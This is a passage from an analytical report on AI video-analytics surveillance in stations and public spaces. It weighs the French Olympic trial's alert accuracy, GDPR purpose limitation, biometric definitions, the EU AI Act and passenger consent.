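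The French Olympic trial avoided some of these problems. Its decree listed eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, overcrowding and a person on the ground after a fall, but not loitering or sitting. Artiguelong had argued before the Games that the software could not work without examining people's bodies and gestures, though whether that makes the data biometric is a separate legal dispute. The committee that evaluated the trial found that the system did not violate civil liberties in its design or use, which is important evidence against the view that analysing behaviour is bound to violate people's rights. But that finding applies to the French system with its short list of events, not to a system that looks for people who are "loitering for no reason".

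### Do people behave differently?

Opponents often say that surveillance has a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid lawful behaviour because they fear how others will interpret it. Schwarzbeck notes that people at Kottbusser Tor cannot know how to behave to avoid arousing suspicion. That is a reason to expect a chilling effect, but it doesn't show that one exists.

The most direct evidence comes from Hamburg, where social workers told Knopp's team that people were avoiding Hansaplatz, which made it harder to find and advise those they were trying to help. But Knopp stressed that the cameras were only one of many measures on the square, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the cameras, let alone to the software.

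Berlin's interior ministry acknowledged in March that people of interest to the police were moving to side streets because of surveillance pressure at Kottbusser Tor. The behaviour analysis began months later, so the software cannot have caused this. A study for the city's health ministry concluded that repressive measures mostly push the drug scene from one place to another.

The police also think that cameras change behaviour. Barbara Slowik Meisel, Berlin's police chief, told the committee that crime had fallen wherever German police used video, including at Hamburg's main station and outside Cologne cathedral, though never because of video alone. If cameras deter offenders, they may well deter some other people too, but only those who know about the cameras. Schwarzbeck met four men drinking beer across the street from the cameras who did not know the cameras were there. Any chilling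 effect is therefore likely to be stronger among people who spend whole days on the square than among commuters hurrying to a train.

Some Berlin politicians objected when the police planned to test behaviour analysis at their own workplace, the parliament building. Niklas Schrader, a Left party member, warned that the test could put citizens off visiting their representatives, and Spranger withdrew the plan. Martin Matz, a Social Democrat who defended the new police law, called the choice of site an "Eselei", a piece of stupidity.

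Schrader made the same point about Kottbusser Tor, which has doctors' surgeries, law firms and drug advice services. Outreach workers had written to Schrader that they feared losing clients. The police chief said technical measures would protect entrances and windows, and the Mannheim system already blurs whole façades, but clients would still have to cross the square to reach the door.

This evidence is weak because it consists mainly of interviews and official impressions, and none of it separates the effect of the software from that of ordinary cameras and patrols. A better test would follow the example of the Stockholm suicide study and compare stations with and without the software, before and after its introduction. Researchers could measure how long people stay and count how many sit down and use nearby advice services. Until somebody does this, the chilling effect remains a reasonable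 suspicion, with a stronger case for homeless people and drug users than for ordinary passengers.

### New functions by software update

La Quadrature du Net accuses French governments of a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension seems too minor to prompt a real public debate about the whole. Artiguelong calls this a ratchet effect and cites the emergency powers that France moved into ordinary law in 2017. She predicted in 2024 that the Olympic trial would outlast the Games, and parliament has since extended it to 2030.

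Such steps cost little because the cameras and cables are already in place and only the software has to change. At the Berlin hearing, Müller said that his team wanted to add weapon detection next, starting with the posture of a person raising a gun. He argued that such an alert would have saved the two people whom a gunman killed in Halle in 2019 after failing to get into a synagogue. Nobody can verify that, since officers would still have had to reach the gunman in time, but arguments like this can make a new function hard to refuse. Berlin bought its software from another company, Staige, so Fraunhofer's plans indicate how the technology is developing rather than what the Berlin police will do.

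Some politicians at the hearing wanted the city to go further. Burkard Dregger, of the governing Christian Democrats, asked why the city was bothering with a pilot instead of a full rollout. Thorsten Weiß of the far-right AfD regretted the ban on biometric recognition and suggested public transport stations as further sites.

The police answer that the law sets clear limits. This is a strong reply for facial recognition, because the police could not lawfully use it live unless parliament first changed the law. A change made by public vote in parliament would not be function creep in Koops's sense. The limits are much looser for behaviour. Mannheim has a list of 15 categories that its software must distinguish, including harmless ones such as dancing and hugging, but Schwarzbeck reports that Berlin has no such list. Since the law does not name the behaviours either, the police could probably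 add a new behaviour without another vote.

Vasili Franco, a Green member, asked twice whether the police would use the footage to train other AI systems or feed it into data analysis, which Franco said sections 42d and 47a of the police law allow. Oliver Türpe, the force's chief digital officer, replied that training would probably use only alerts that officers had assessed. Nobody answered the question about data analysis.

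None of this makes expansion inevitable. The parliament building came off the list after public criticism, and the Left wants to dismantle the cameras at Kottbusser Tor. Slowik Meisel said that the police would have to reconsider if 99.9% of alerts proved false, although for now they plan to do the evaluation themselves. An alarm for people on the tracks could also be updated, so the possibility of an update is a poor reason to reject every system. But it does raise the questions of who can authorise a new function and who would notice if the police added one without permission.

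Opponents have grounds to question the surveillance at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin. In 2024 the city's data protection commissioner inspected older cameras that the police had installed to protect their station above the square, and found that they also filmed the pavements and road below. The commissioner concluded that this surveillance had no sufficient legal basis and interfered disproportionately with the rights of passers-by (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2025).

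## The case for permission limited to named purposes

Data protection authorities and many legislators judge automated surveillance by its purpose. They think the same software on the same camera can be acceptable for one use and unlawful for another, so the law should name the permitted uses before anyone switches the software on.

CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) applies this reasoning to eight French towns that ran video analysis software. Some towns used it to flag suspected offences, such as illegal parking, or "abnormal" events, such as people gathering, which CNIL said French law generally forbids. Towns could legally count pedestrians, lorries and bicycles if they told people about it, though some had not. They could also search recordings, for example for a number plate, when judicial investigators formally asked them to, but municipal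 police could not start such a search themselves. CNIL ordered six of the eight towns to comply with the law.

Some French legislators had already called for rules of this kind. A 2023 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, described augmented cameras as a decision aid whose uses must be defined in advance, and said it was up to the legislature to fill the gap in the law.

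### CNIL's position on augmented cameras

CNIL published its general position on augmented cameras in July 2022. According to ActuIA, it wrote that they are "in no way a simple technical 'extension' of existing cameras", because automated analysis changes what a camera is. An operator with permission to film a platform therefore does not automatically have permission to analyse the footage. This answers the operators' argument that the cameras are already there.

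*CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces* calls for a separate assessment of each use, because targeted advertising in a place popular with children carries different risks from anonymous statistics. It does not reject the technology outright, but recommends using it as little as possible.

CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) sets out what kind of permission each use needs. A public authority needs a specific law passed by parliament to detect or pursue offences. A town needs such a law even to spot illegally dumped rubbish with its street cameras. Most other uses need at least a regulation, because people cannot in practice opt out of the analysis and only a legal text can set aside their right to object.

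Collecting statistics does not require a legal text, provided that the results are anonymous and nobody uses the system to make immediate decisions. CNIL gives the example of a metro that counts passengers so that a screen can show which carriages have the most room. By the same reasoning, if staff used the count to decide when to close an entrance, the system would have an operational purpose and would probably need a legal text, even though the software would be doing the same thing.

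An alarm for people on the tracks also leads to immediate action, so it cannot count as statistics. Even this use, which has the best safety case, therefore seems to need a legal text in France.

### Necessity, proportionality and impact assessments

These rules build on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and to use no more of it than those purposes require. Article 6 requires a legal basis for using the data. Consent rarely works for cameras that film everybody, so a public transport authority will usually rely on its public tasks and a private company on its legitimate interests.

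The GDPR applies even if the software does not identify anyone by name. The Comité d'évaluation quotes CNIL's view that analysing pictures of people uses personal data, even when the operator deletes or anonymises the pictures almost at once.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019) illustrate the necessity test with a shopkeeper who wants cameras because of vandalism. National crime figures are not enough to justify the cameras, but figures for the neighbourhood may be. By the same reasoning, a railway operator could not justify cameras at a quiet station merely by citing the number of suicides on Europe's railways. Stockholm's transport authority had a better argument, because it chose stations with more trespassing.

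CNIL also considers how well the software works. If the software misses most falls, an operator can hardly claim to need it for detecting them.

A measure can be necessary and still be disproportionate, meaning that it intrudes too much for the good it does. EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) says that a restaurant may not put cameras in its toilets to prevent accidents, because people expect not to be watched there. This rules out a use with a real safety benefit, since people do collapse in toilets. Mondaq's *Surveillance or safeguard* reports that in 2025 CNIL found that cameras estimating customers' ages before they buy restricted goods were neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because customers had to submit to facial analysis just to buy something.

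An operator must usually set out this reasoning in an impact assessment before it starts monitoring. The GDPR requires one for systematic, large-scale monitoring of places open to the public, which would include most big stations. In the assessment, the operator describes the system and its purpose, explains why the system is needed, identifies the risks to people and sets out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the operator must consult the data protection authority.

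The weakness is that the organisation that wants the system also writes the assessment, if it writes one at all. French police investigators had used BriefCam and similar programs since 2015, but CNIL found in 2024 that the interior ministry still had not sent it all the required assessments. Meanwhile, a software update had added facial recognition, which an assessment written earlier could easily have missed. Officials had been told that using the function was illegal, but CNIL learned that someone had used it in one investigation. CNIL ordered the ministry to remove or disable it.

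### When an operator wants to reuse footage

Suppose cameras at a station detect people on the tracks, and the operator keeps the footage for 14 days. Over a year the software reports 120 people, 70 of whom entered from the same end of platform 2, where a ramp for track workers looks like an exit. One of the cameras also shows the ticket gates.

The operator's architects want to use the footage to redesign the platform. The revenue team wants to search the footage for people who jumped the gates and prosecute them. The commercial team wants to use it to estimate the age and sex of people who stop in front of each poster and sell the results to advertisers, who would use them to choose which advertisement to show to whom.

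Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five things to consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

| | Redesign the platform | Prosecute fare evaders | Sell advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the original purpose | Close: both keep people off the tracks | Weak | None |
| Context, including what passengers expect | Few would be surprised | Some expect cameras to catch evaders, but not track-safety cameras | Most would be surprised |
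| Nature of the data | Places and times of entry | Evidence of an offence | Estimated age and sex |
| Possible consequences | A safer platform | A fine or criminal record | Advertisers target people by their appearance |
| Safeguards | Remove the people and keep the numbers | Staff can check matches, but must identify the person | Grouping the results would help |
| Likely answer | Compatible | Incompatible without a law that allows it | Incompatible |

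The redesign easily passes the compatibility test. The architects only need to know where and when people entered, so the operator can record this for each alert and delete the pictures after 14 days as usual. The GDPR also treats statistical uses as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards. The redesign might fail the test if the architects asked to keep three years of recognisable footage.

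Prosecuting fare evaders is the hardest case. The revenue team can fairly say that nobody has a right to travel without paying, but to find the evaders it would have to analyse everyone who used the gates, using footage that the operator justified by the danger on the tracks. Anonymity, the best safeguard for the redesign, is impossible here because the team has to identify the evaders.

Article 6(4) allows an incompatible use if the person consents or if a law permits it. The law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as prosecuting crime. So parliament could authorise the revenue team's search, but the operator could not do so by itself.

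Suppose instead that one man jumps the gate and then runs across the tracks. The alarm goes off for its original purpose, and staff see both offences. Giving the police that recording is a much smaller step than searching two weeks of footage for other fare evaders.

Advertising fails almost every part of the test. The EDPB names marketing as an example of a "totally different and unexpected" use of security cameras. If the commercial team wanted only a count of the people passing each poster, it could argue that the use was statistical. Choosing advertisements by age and sex goes much further. IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras* notes that when CNIL drafted its 2022 position, it had already discussed billboards that choose advertisements by the mood, age and gender of passers-by.

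### Are body shape and movement biometric data?

The GDPR protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary pictures. Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify people uniquely, with limited exceptions.

La Quadrature du Net told the committee that evaluated the French Olympic trial that people's silhouettes could count as biometric data. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme made the same argument about how people walk. They have a point, because software can recognise some people by their walk, and a moving stick figure preserves part of that information. On this reading, whether data is biometric depends on what it could reveal, even if nobody uses it that way yet.

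But an ordinary video could also reveal who someone is, and under the GDPR's introductory text, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them with technology that allows unique identification. CNIL's distinction between augmented and biometric cameras also depends on whether the purpose is to identify someone. On this reading, Article 9 does not cover a stick figure that only helps to detect a fall.

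The Comité d'évaluation took the second view, but its wording is confusing. It asked whether detecting a silhouette amounted to using biometric data, and then whether staff, once alerted, could lawfully find the same person on other cameras. It wrote that it had adopted "une réponse affirmative" (a positive answer). This must mean that the practice was lawful, not that silhouettes are biometric, because the committee had just said that the software used no biometric data, or even identifying details such as the colour of someone's clothes.

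The committee gave little reasoning for this. It cited the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which had said the systems would not use biometric data. But the court's opinion was on the bill, not on software it had examined.

Article 9 can apply to tracking even when the organisation does not know the person's name. Under the EDPB's final guidelines, it applies when an organisation stores biometric templates to detect that a person has come back or has entered another area. A system that matches faces or body measurements between cameras would probably be covered, while one that only estimates age and sex would not. Software that follows a person by the colour of their coat might also fall outside Article 9, because a coat is not part of the body, although the software could track that person just as closely.

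### What the EU AI Act does

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices and sets extra duties for others it classes as high-risk. These duties include managing risks, checking data, keeping technical records and making sure people can oversee the system. The Act applies alongside the GDPR, so a use it permits can still breach the GDPR.

| Level of analysis | Banned | High-risk | Largely left alone |
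|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an event | Nothing specific | Possibly, if police use it to assess whether someone will offend | An alarm for a fall or a person on the tracks |
| Tracking a person | Nothing specific | Possibly, if it matches faces or bodies against stored templates | Following a temporary number on one camera |
| Sorting people by traits | Using biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Using biometric data to infer other protected traits, or emotions | Detecting objects, such as bicycles |
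| Identifying a person | Live identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions | Most other remote biometric identification | Checking that a person is who they claim to be |

Clear limits are hardest to set for sorting. For example, TfL's wheelchair alert would be hard to classify in the EU because it reveals a disability by recognising a wheelchair rather than a person's body.

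There is also some doubt about whether event detection is high-risk. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that police use probably did not make the French system high-risk, since the system improved the result of work that people had already done. That description fits poorly, because the software's main selling point is that it finds things before anyone has looked. The conclusion may still be right for a simple zone alarm, which does not assess anybody's likelihood of committing a crime. The committee also doubted that the system fell under the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, which mentions road traffic but not railways.

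The AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so it does not ban reading passengers' emotions. A station is a workplace for its staff, however, and an operator would have to make sure that the software did not read their emotions too. The Act classes emotion recognition used on passengers as high-risk, and the operator must generally tell them that it is in use.

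The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring people's intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's reference to unique identification, so it may cover movements that could not identify anyone, although according to the Act's introductory text the two laws should be read together. A European version of the Montreal suicide risk score could therefore be high-risk, even though its developers deny that it reads intentions. Stockholm's location-based alarm would be much less likely to be high-risk on these grounds.

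The bans have applied since February 2025, except for those added later. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them just before the deadline. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

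In December 2026, an operator that wants to read passengers' emotions faces neither a ban nor the main high-risk duties under the AI Act. The GDPR is still the more important obstacle.

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR but no equivalent of the AI Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the compatibility test but added a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible. The list includes detecting crime and prosecuting offenders, as long as the reuse is necessary. Ministers can extend the list through regulations.

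This could change the answer for the revenue team, because fare evasion can be a crime in Britain. The team would still need a legal basis and would have to show that searching everyone's footage was necessary and proportionate. But the rules against function creep would be considerably looser, because the cameras' original purpose of protecting people on the tracks would no longer be enough to rule out the search.

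The United States has no general federal law that limits the reuse of personal data in this way. Many state privacy laws exempt public bodies, which run most of the country's city railways. Illinois requires private companies to get consent before they scan faces, but the law does not cover state or local government. The Constitution restricts searches by public authorities, but courts have generally given people little protection from being filmed in public.

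American legislatures can still limit particular uses. In 2024 New York State prohibited the MTA from using facial recognition and other biometric technology to enforce fares. The law clearly limits one purpose, but it does not stop the MTA from testing software designed to detect "erratic movement" on platforms.

### Does a purpose such as "security" limit anything?

Opponents can reply that naming a purpose achieves little if the purpose is "security", since almost any new function could serve it. European regulators largely agree. The EDPB says "safety" or "for your safety" is too vague, and organisations must document a purpose for every camera. Kagan reports in *Video Surveillance Under GDPR* that the final guidelines kept the rule about "safety". In its 2026 summary, the EDPB also rejects "property protection" and suggests "preventing theft in the warehouse" instead.

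The same applies to laws. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports the EDPB's view that a law should set specific objectives and not give the police a general power to use facial recognition to maintain order. A useful test is whether the wording would stop an operator from doing something it wanted to do. Permission for "security" would rarely do so, but permission for "detecting people on the tracks so that staff can stop trains" would rule out searches for fare evaders, beggars and lost property.

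The French Olympic law had the fairly broad purpose of protecting large events from terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, but the rules also limited where and when the software could run and which events it could detect. According to the Comité d'évaluation, these limits made a difference. When someone seemed to be sabotaging optical cables at the Olympic site in Versailles, the Paris police decided not to use the software to find the culprit because they were unsure whether the law allowed it. Officers watched the footage themselves and found that a marten was responsible.

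RATP was similarly cautious. It wanted to test the detection of crowd movements in a closed station, with its own staff as the crowd, but dropped the idea because it was not sure this was legal. So the rules prevented some uses that would have done little harm, which is a drawback of strict limits.

In a more troubling example from the committee, software that detects people in a closed area, such as a metro depot, may also lead staff to someone spraying graffiti. The committee said that staff may intervene, provided the operator installed the software there because of terrorism or danger to people. If the operator had chosen the camera to catch graffiti artists, the same alert would be a misuse of the system.

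An outsider cannot tell these two cases apart by looking at the camera or the alert. The best evidence is what the operator wrote down before it switched the software on, so it matters that the EDPB advises operators to document past incidents and a purpose for each camera. If the depot's records show twenty cases of graffiti and none of anyone in danger, it will be hard to believe that the software is there for people's safety.

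## How accurate and useful the alerts have been

Whether the software is necessary depends partly on how well it works, except for opponents who object to the analysis itself and would do so even if every alert were correct. The fullest public evidence on how well it works comes from the French trial of 2024.

### What precision leaves out

Precision is the share of alerts that report a real event, and recall is the share of real events that trigger an alert. Suppose software at a station raises 60 alerts in a month for people on the tracks, and 40 are correct. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If 50 people went onto the tracks that month, the software missed ten of them, so its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

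Engineers can usually improve either precision or the share of people detected at the expense of the other. If they set a stricter threshold for alerts, the software might raise only 20, all of them correct. Precision would rise to 100%, but the software would miss 30 of the 50 people. An operator that published only its precision could present this as an improvement.

*Reconnaissance faciale* (Rahouadj, 2026) reports that British police scanned 500,000 faces in a six-month test of live facial recognition and received one alert, which was false. The system's precision was therefore zero, even though it wrongly flagged only one of the 500,000 faces.

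Precision also doesn't measure whether a correct alert is relevant to operations, and it is sometimes unclear whether an alert is correct. The Comité d'évaluation gave the example of a suitcase that stands alone for a minute because its owner is just outside the picture. The committee thought it fair to call this a successful detection, since a member of staff ought to check.

### How the French trial worked

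RATP, SNCF, the Paris police and the town of Cannes ran the software at 33 events between April and December 2024, on about 800 cameras in about 70 places. Cannes used a product from Videtics, and the others used one from its competitor Wintics. A national testing laboratory had already compared five products on video that the interior ministry made for the test. Results in real stations differed, partly because the cameras were in different positions.

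RATP and SNCF each analysed up to 300 camera feeds at a time, looking for people in forbidden areas, abandoned objects, overcrowding and sudden crowd movements. At RATP, staff in a separate room checked every alert and passed the serious ones to the security control centre. Each alert gave the camera and the type of event, but did not mark where in the picture it was. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF did not want one because it preferred its staff to judge the picture without being influenced by the software.

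Missed events were much harder to count than false alerts, because somebody would have had to watch the same video and note everything that happened. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the operators rarely had the staff for this. SNCF checked the incidents reported to its control centre and found none that the software should have detected but missed. This is weak evidence that the software missed little, since those reports only include incidents that somebody noticed, and SNCF wants the software because nobody is watching most of its cameras.

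The Paris police did not check for missed events until the committee asked. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software had detected two police patrols inside a forbidden zone. The police then confirmed that no other patrols had been there that day, so the software had missed none. The committee would have liked staff to stage more events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, to see whether an alert followed. Without such tests, the French figures provide a lot of evidence about precision but very little about recall.

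### Results by type of event

The committee reached very different verdicts on the eight types of event.

| Event | Who tested it | Verdict in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | All four | Satisfactory overall |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Police, Cannes | Satisfactory overall |
| Overcrowding | All four | Satisfactory overall |
| Sudden crowd movement | All four | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
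| Abandoned object | RATP, SNCF, Cannes | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes | Uneven |
| Fire | Police, Cannes | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Police, Cannes | Very unsatisfactory |

Some of the more favourable assessments depend on how staff set the software. For overcrowding, operators often chose a high threshold, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, so that alerts would not disturb their staff. SNCF reported a precision of 100% for overcrowding during the Olympics, but this was based on five alerts. Software whose alerts were correct 55% of the time would still produce five correct alerts in a row about once in twenty attempts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movement alerts so high that it received none during the Games.

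The result for falls is more damaging to the operators' case, because helping passengers who have collapsed is one of the software's most attractive uses. When the Paris police tried fall detection during the set-up phase, the software confused people with any object of similar size on the street, so they did not use it operationally. In Cannes, the software reported a pavement as a person on the ground. Better training might fix these mistakes, but the software would still have to distinguish people who have fallen from people who have chosen to lie down. Neither RATP nor SNCF tested this function, so the trial's results come from streets and event sites and provide no direct evidence about falls on platforms.

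### RATP's alerts during the Olympics

According to RATP's figures for the Olympics, the software raised 1,546 alerts for people in forbidden areas, of which 1,222 were true and 324 false, a precision of 79%. Only 11 of the 1,546 alerts, or about one in 141, were operationally useful.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Useful alerts | Alerts for each useful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
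| Forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 | 141 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 | 97 |
| Overcrowding | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 | 346 |
| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 | 149 |

Overcrowding alerts were the most precise but the least useful. Nearly four in five abandoned-object alerts were wrong, but staff acted on a larger share of them than of the overcrowding alerts. An operator that chose its functions by precision alone would keep the overcrowding alerts and drop the more useful abandoned-object alerts.

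The 14 useful alerts match the number that RATP's staff passed to the security control centre during the Olympics, so "useful" seems to mean only that staff thought an alert deserved a second look. Over the whole trial, staff passed on 62 cases. RATP described these as operational interventions, but the Comité d'évaluation wrote that only a few led to anyone intervening.

The figure of one in 141 may also understate how useful the alerts were. RATP allowed the software to repeat an alert for the same camera and zone after 30 seconds, so a worker who spent five minutes in a forbidden area could have set off about ten. The 1,546 alerts may therefore represent far fewer incidents. If so, the share of incidents that mattered was higher than one in 141.

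The number of alerts was manageable during the Olympics, when RATP ran the software for 20 days and received about 104 alerts a day. If each took two minutes to check, staff would need about three and a half hours a day. But the software was analysing footage from at most 300 of RATP's 14,000 cameras. At the same rate, the whole network would produce nearly 4,900 alerts a day, which would take about 160 hours to check. RATP would presumably leave out cameras in low-risk places to reduce this workload.

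### SNCF, Cannes and the Paris police

SNCF's results were similar. Over 56 days of operation, it counted 660 true and 233 false alerts for people in forbidden areas, so 74% were true. Only 206 of its 629 object alerts (33%) were true.

SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were true, which does not quite fit its other figures. It counted 102 true object alerts and five true overcrowding alerts during the Games. Even if all 660 true alerts for forbidden areas had also come during the Games, the total would be 767 out of 989, or 78%. The real figure was probably lower, because this calculation assumes every forbidden-area alert at SNCF's other events was false.

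Of those 102 true object alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment. SNCF considered only 21 of the 270 object alerts relevant, or about one in 13. That is a much higher rate than RATP's one in 97, but SNCF used a looser test. It counted an object as potentially relevant if staff could not see inside it, as with a suitcase or an opaque bin bag, whereas RATP counted cases that staff passed on.

SNCF's staff intervened seven times in the whole trial, six times because of people in forbidden areas and once because of an abandoned object. One of those six led to a fine for a person in a tunnel closed to the public. SNCF's share of the trial's budget was about €238,000, or €34,000 for each intervention. The figures do not show how many of the interventions may have saved a life rather than only led to a fine, so it is unclear whether this was good value.

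At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms from 17 cameras in 13 days, an average of one every 30 seconds. Only one police officer was on duty per shift to handle them, and probably could not have given each one proper attention. Officers processed 25,639 alarms, none of which required anyone to go and help. Some alarms correctly detected people in forbidden areas, but those people were the festival's own security guards. Staff told the Comité d'évaluation that the work was discouraging.

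The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics. During the Paralympics they recorded 431 detections, nearly all for overcrowding, of which 45 were false. They said 55 detections, about one in eight, were useful and led the command room to act. This was by far the best result in the trial. Yet the committee counted only one police intervention in a situation that officers would otherwise have missed. Both figures could be right if the command room mostly acted on crowds that officers on the ground could already see.

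That one intervention was at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software monitored a large uninhabited area across the river from the sports venue. Conditions were close to ideal for the software because nobody was supposed to be there, the area had no permanent patrols, and officers on bicycles could reach it quickly. A drone could also check what had set off an alert.

### Why the software made mistakes

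Many false alerts for people on the tracks occurred because a camera image is flat. When someone stands near the platform edge, their head and chest may overlap the rails in the image even though their feet are on the platform. If the zone covers that part of the image, the software reports a person on the track. Checking only the feet, as in the earlier example of the man with the phone, would avoid many of these errors, but it could miss somebody leaning out in front of a train.

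SNCF's software initially struggled to distinguish the outline of a train from the track beneath it, so it wrongly reported passengers who were getting on or off. It also missed people inside the detection zone when dense crowds hid them.

Reflections, shadows and puddles also set off alerts. Staff had adjusted the software in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to switch some cameras off temporarily. Of SNCF's 168 false object alerts during the Games, 94 were for station furniture and 35 for things such as reflections and puddles. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software flagged branches, animals and insects as intruders.

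Darkness is a more difficult problem for railways because, according to the Comité d'évaluation, most intrusions on the tracks happen at night, when the software worked much less well, even with infrared. It did better in enclosed spaces such as metro corridors, so a metro may get more from the same product than a railway with open tracks.

To detect abandoned objects, the software has to work out whether a bag's owner is nearby. It sometimes failed to detect owners who were sitting down, whose legs were behind their luggage, or whose clothes were close to the colour of the floor. It also could not tell one person from another, so if a man walked away from his bag and a woman then stopped beside it, the software could treat the bag as hers.

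An engineer could reduce this second error by having the software record who arrived with the bag and follow that person when they walk away, but it would then have to track everyone with luggage. As with the suicide research in Montreal, the obvious way to make the system more accurate also makes it more intrusive. Some staff wanted to go further. SNCF's video operators suggested automatic real-time searches for people, and RATP's staff suggested following individuals without biometrics.

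The software also sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee considered this more serious than the errors involving benches and bins. Staff can reject such an alert at a glance, without needing to approach the person. But someone who spends all day in the same corner could set off repeated alerts, drawing attention to them just for staying there.

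### How far the conditions explain the results

Operators reply that the trial was too short. They had about four months to adjust the software before the Olympics, and most other events lasted only a few days. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the security services of RATP and SNCF received the software only in spring 2024 and could not reorganise their work in time to make the best use of it. The law also required an interior ministry official to be present while staff adjusted the zones and thresholds, so operators could not quickly switch off a camera that kept raising false alerts.

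There is good evidence that alerts become more accurate with time. Only 34% of SNCF's alerts were true during its 23-day set-up phase, compared with at least 56% once the software was in operation. The software did not learn from the stations' video, so the Comité d'évaluation attributed the operators' progress to better settings, more practice and closer work with the supplier.

The alerts in Cannes also improved. For later events, the town chose lower cameras and raised the threshold for alerts. At the festival, the software had reported people with outstretched arms as armed and missed some police officers' guns. By the Christmas market, it was detecting soldiers' rifles and children's toy pistols. Officers responded to one alert at the funfair and found a blunt samurai sword that somebody had won as a prize.

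The evidence for this improvement comes largely from one committee member's visit and the staff she met. It is believable, but a higher threshold reduces alarms whether or not the software has become better at finding real events. Longer preparation did not prevent every mistake. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction of movement backwards, and the supplier fixed it only after the race.

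The other main reply is that too many people were on duty for the software to be useful. About 30,000 police officers and gendarmes, 10,000 soldiers and 16,000 private guards worked on each day of competition (Martineau and Peu, 2025, *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité*). RATP said it passed on so few of its correct alerts because teams were already in the stations.

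This is a fair explanation for the low number of useful alerts, though it doesn't explain why 151 of RATP's 193 object alerts were false. It also doesn't follow that the software would be most useful where there are fewest staff. SNCF avoided stations where nobody could respond in time, because an alert that someone is crossing the tracks is of little use if the nearest guard is several minutes away. That reasoning assumes the response is to send somebody. If staff could stop the train instead, as in Stockholm, the alert might be valuable even at an unstaffed station.

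The number of interventions may also be too narrow a measure. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) argued in *Rapport d'information*, a report for the French Senate, that an alert can help staff decide what to do even if they only look at the picture and conclude that nothing is wrong. Five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue, and one said that the false alerts did not bother him. However, a Paris police officer called the software "perhaps the future, not the present".

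A quick check is useful if it prevents an evacuation, but it is harder to count as a benefit when the software created the doubt, as with the puddles. The committee reported that RATP had halved its response time after an alert, which may matter more to someone on the tracks than the number of interventions.

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. Martineau and Peu also considered it too early to judge. Both reports recommended continuing the experiment.

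Opponents in parliament have since drawn a firmer conclusion. In June 2026, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) said in *Amendement n° CL318* that the evaluations had revealed a fairly blatant lack of effectiveness. That is a reasonable description of the results for fires and falls, but it goes too far for alerts about forbidden areas, which the committee judged satisfactory. In July, Vicot, Allemand and colleagues (2026) still relied on errors from the first phase in *Sous-amendement n° 1091*, such as headlights that set off fire alerts. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues were more careful, saying only that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective.

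The French Human Rights League (LDH) objected in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026) that the authorities had used the lack of convincing results as a reason to prolong the experiment. A longer trial can be justified when the first was as rushed as this one, but only if it is designed to answer the questions the first left open. Counting true and false alerts for more months would give a firmer figure for precision, but it would not show how many people on the tracks the software had missed. Operators could start to find out by sending a member of staff into a closed area and checking whether the software raises an alert.

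## Whether passengers can consent or object

An employee who enters a closed area to test the software can consent to the analysis beforehand. Passengers on an open platform don't have that choice, so operators have to justify the analysis on grounds other than consent.

### Why entering a station is not consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given. People must give it through a clear action, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

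Suppose a commuter passes a poster about "augmented" cameras on her way into a station. She is not informed if she doesn't notice it. If she does notice it, she may welcome an alarm for people on the tracks but dislike one for people sitting on the floor, and she cannot express that preference by entering the station. She also has to get to work, and her consent isn't free if refusing leaves her worse off, for example with a longer journey every day. If she changes her mind on the platform, the software will keep analysing her until she leaves the camera's view.

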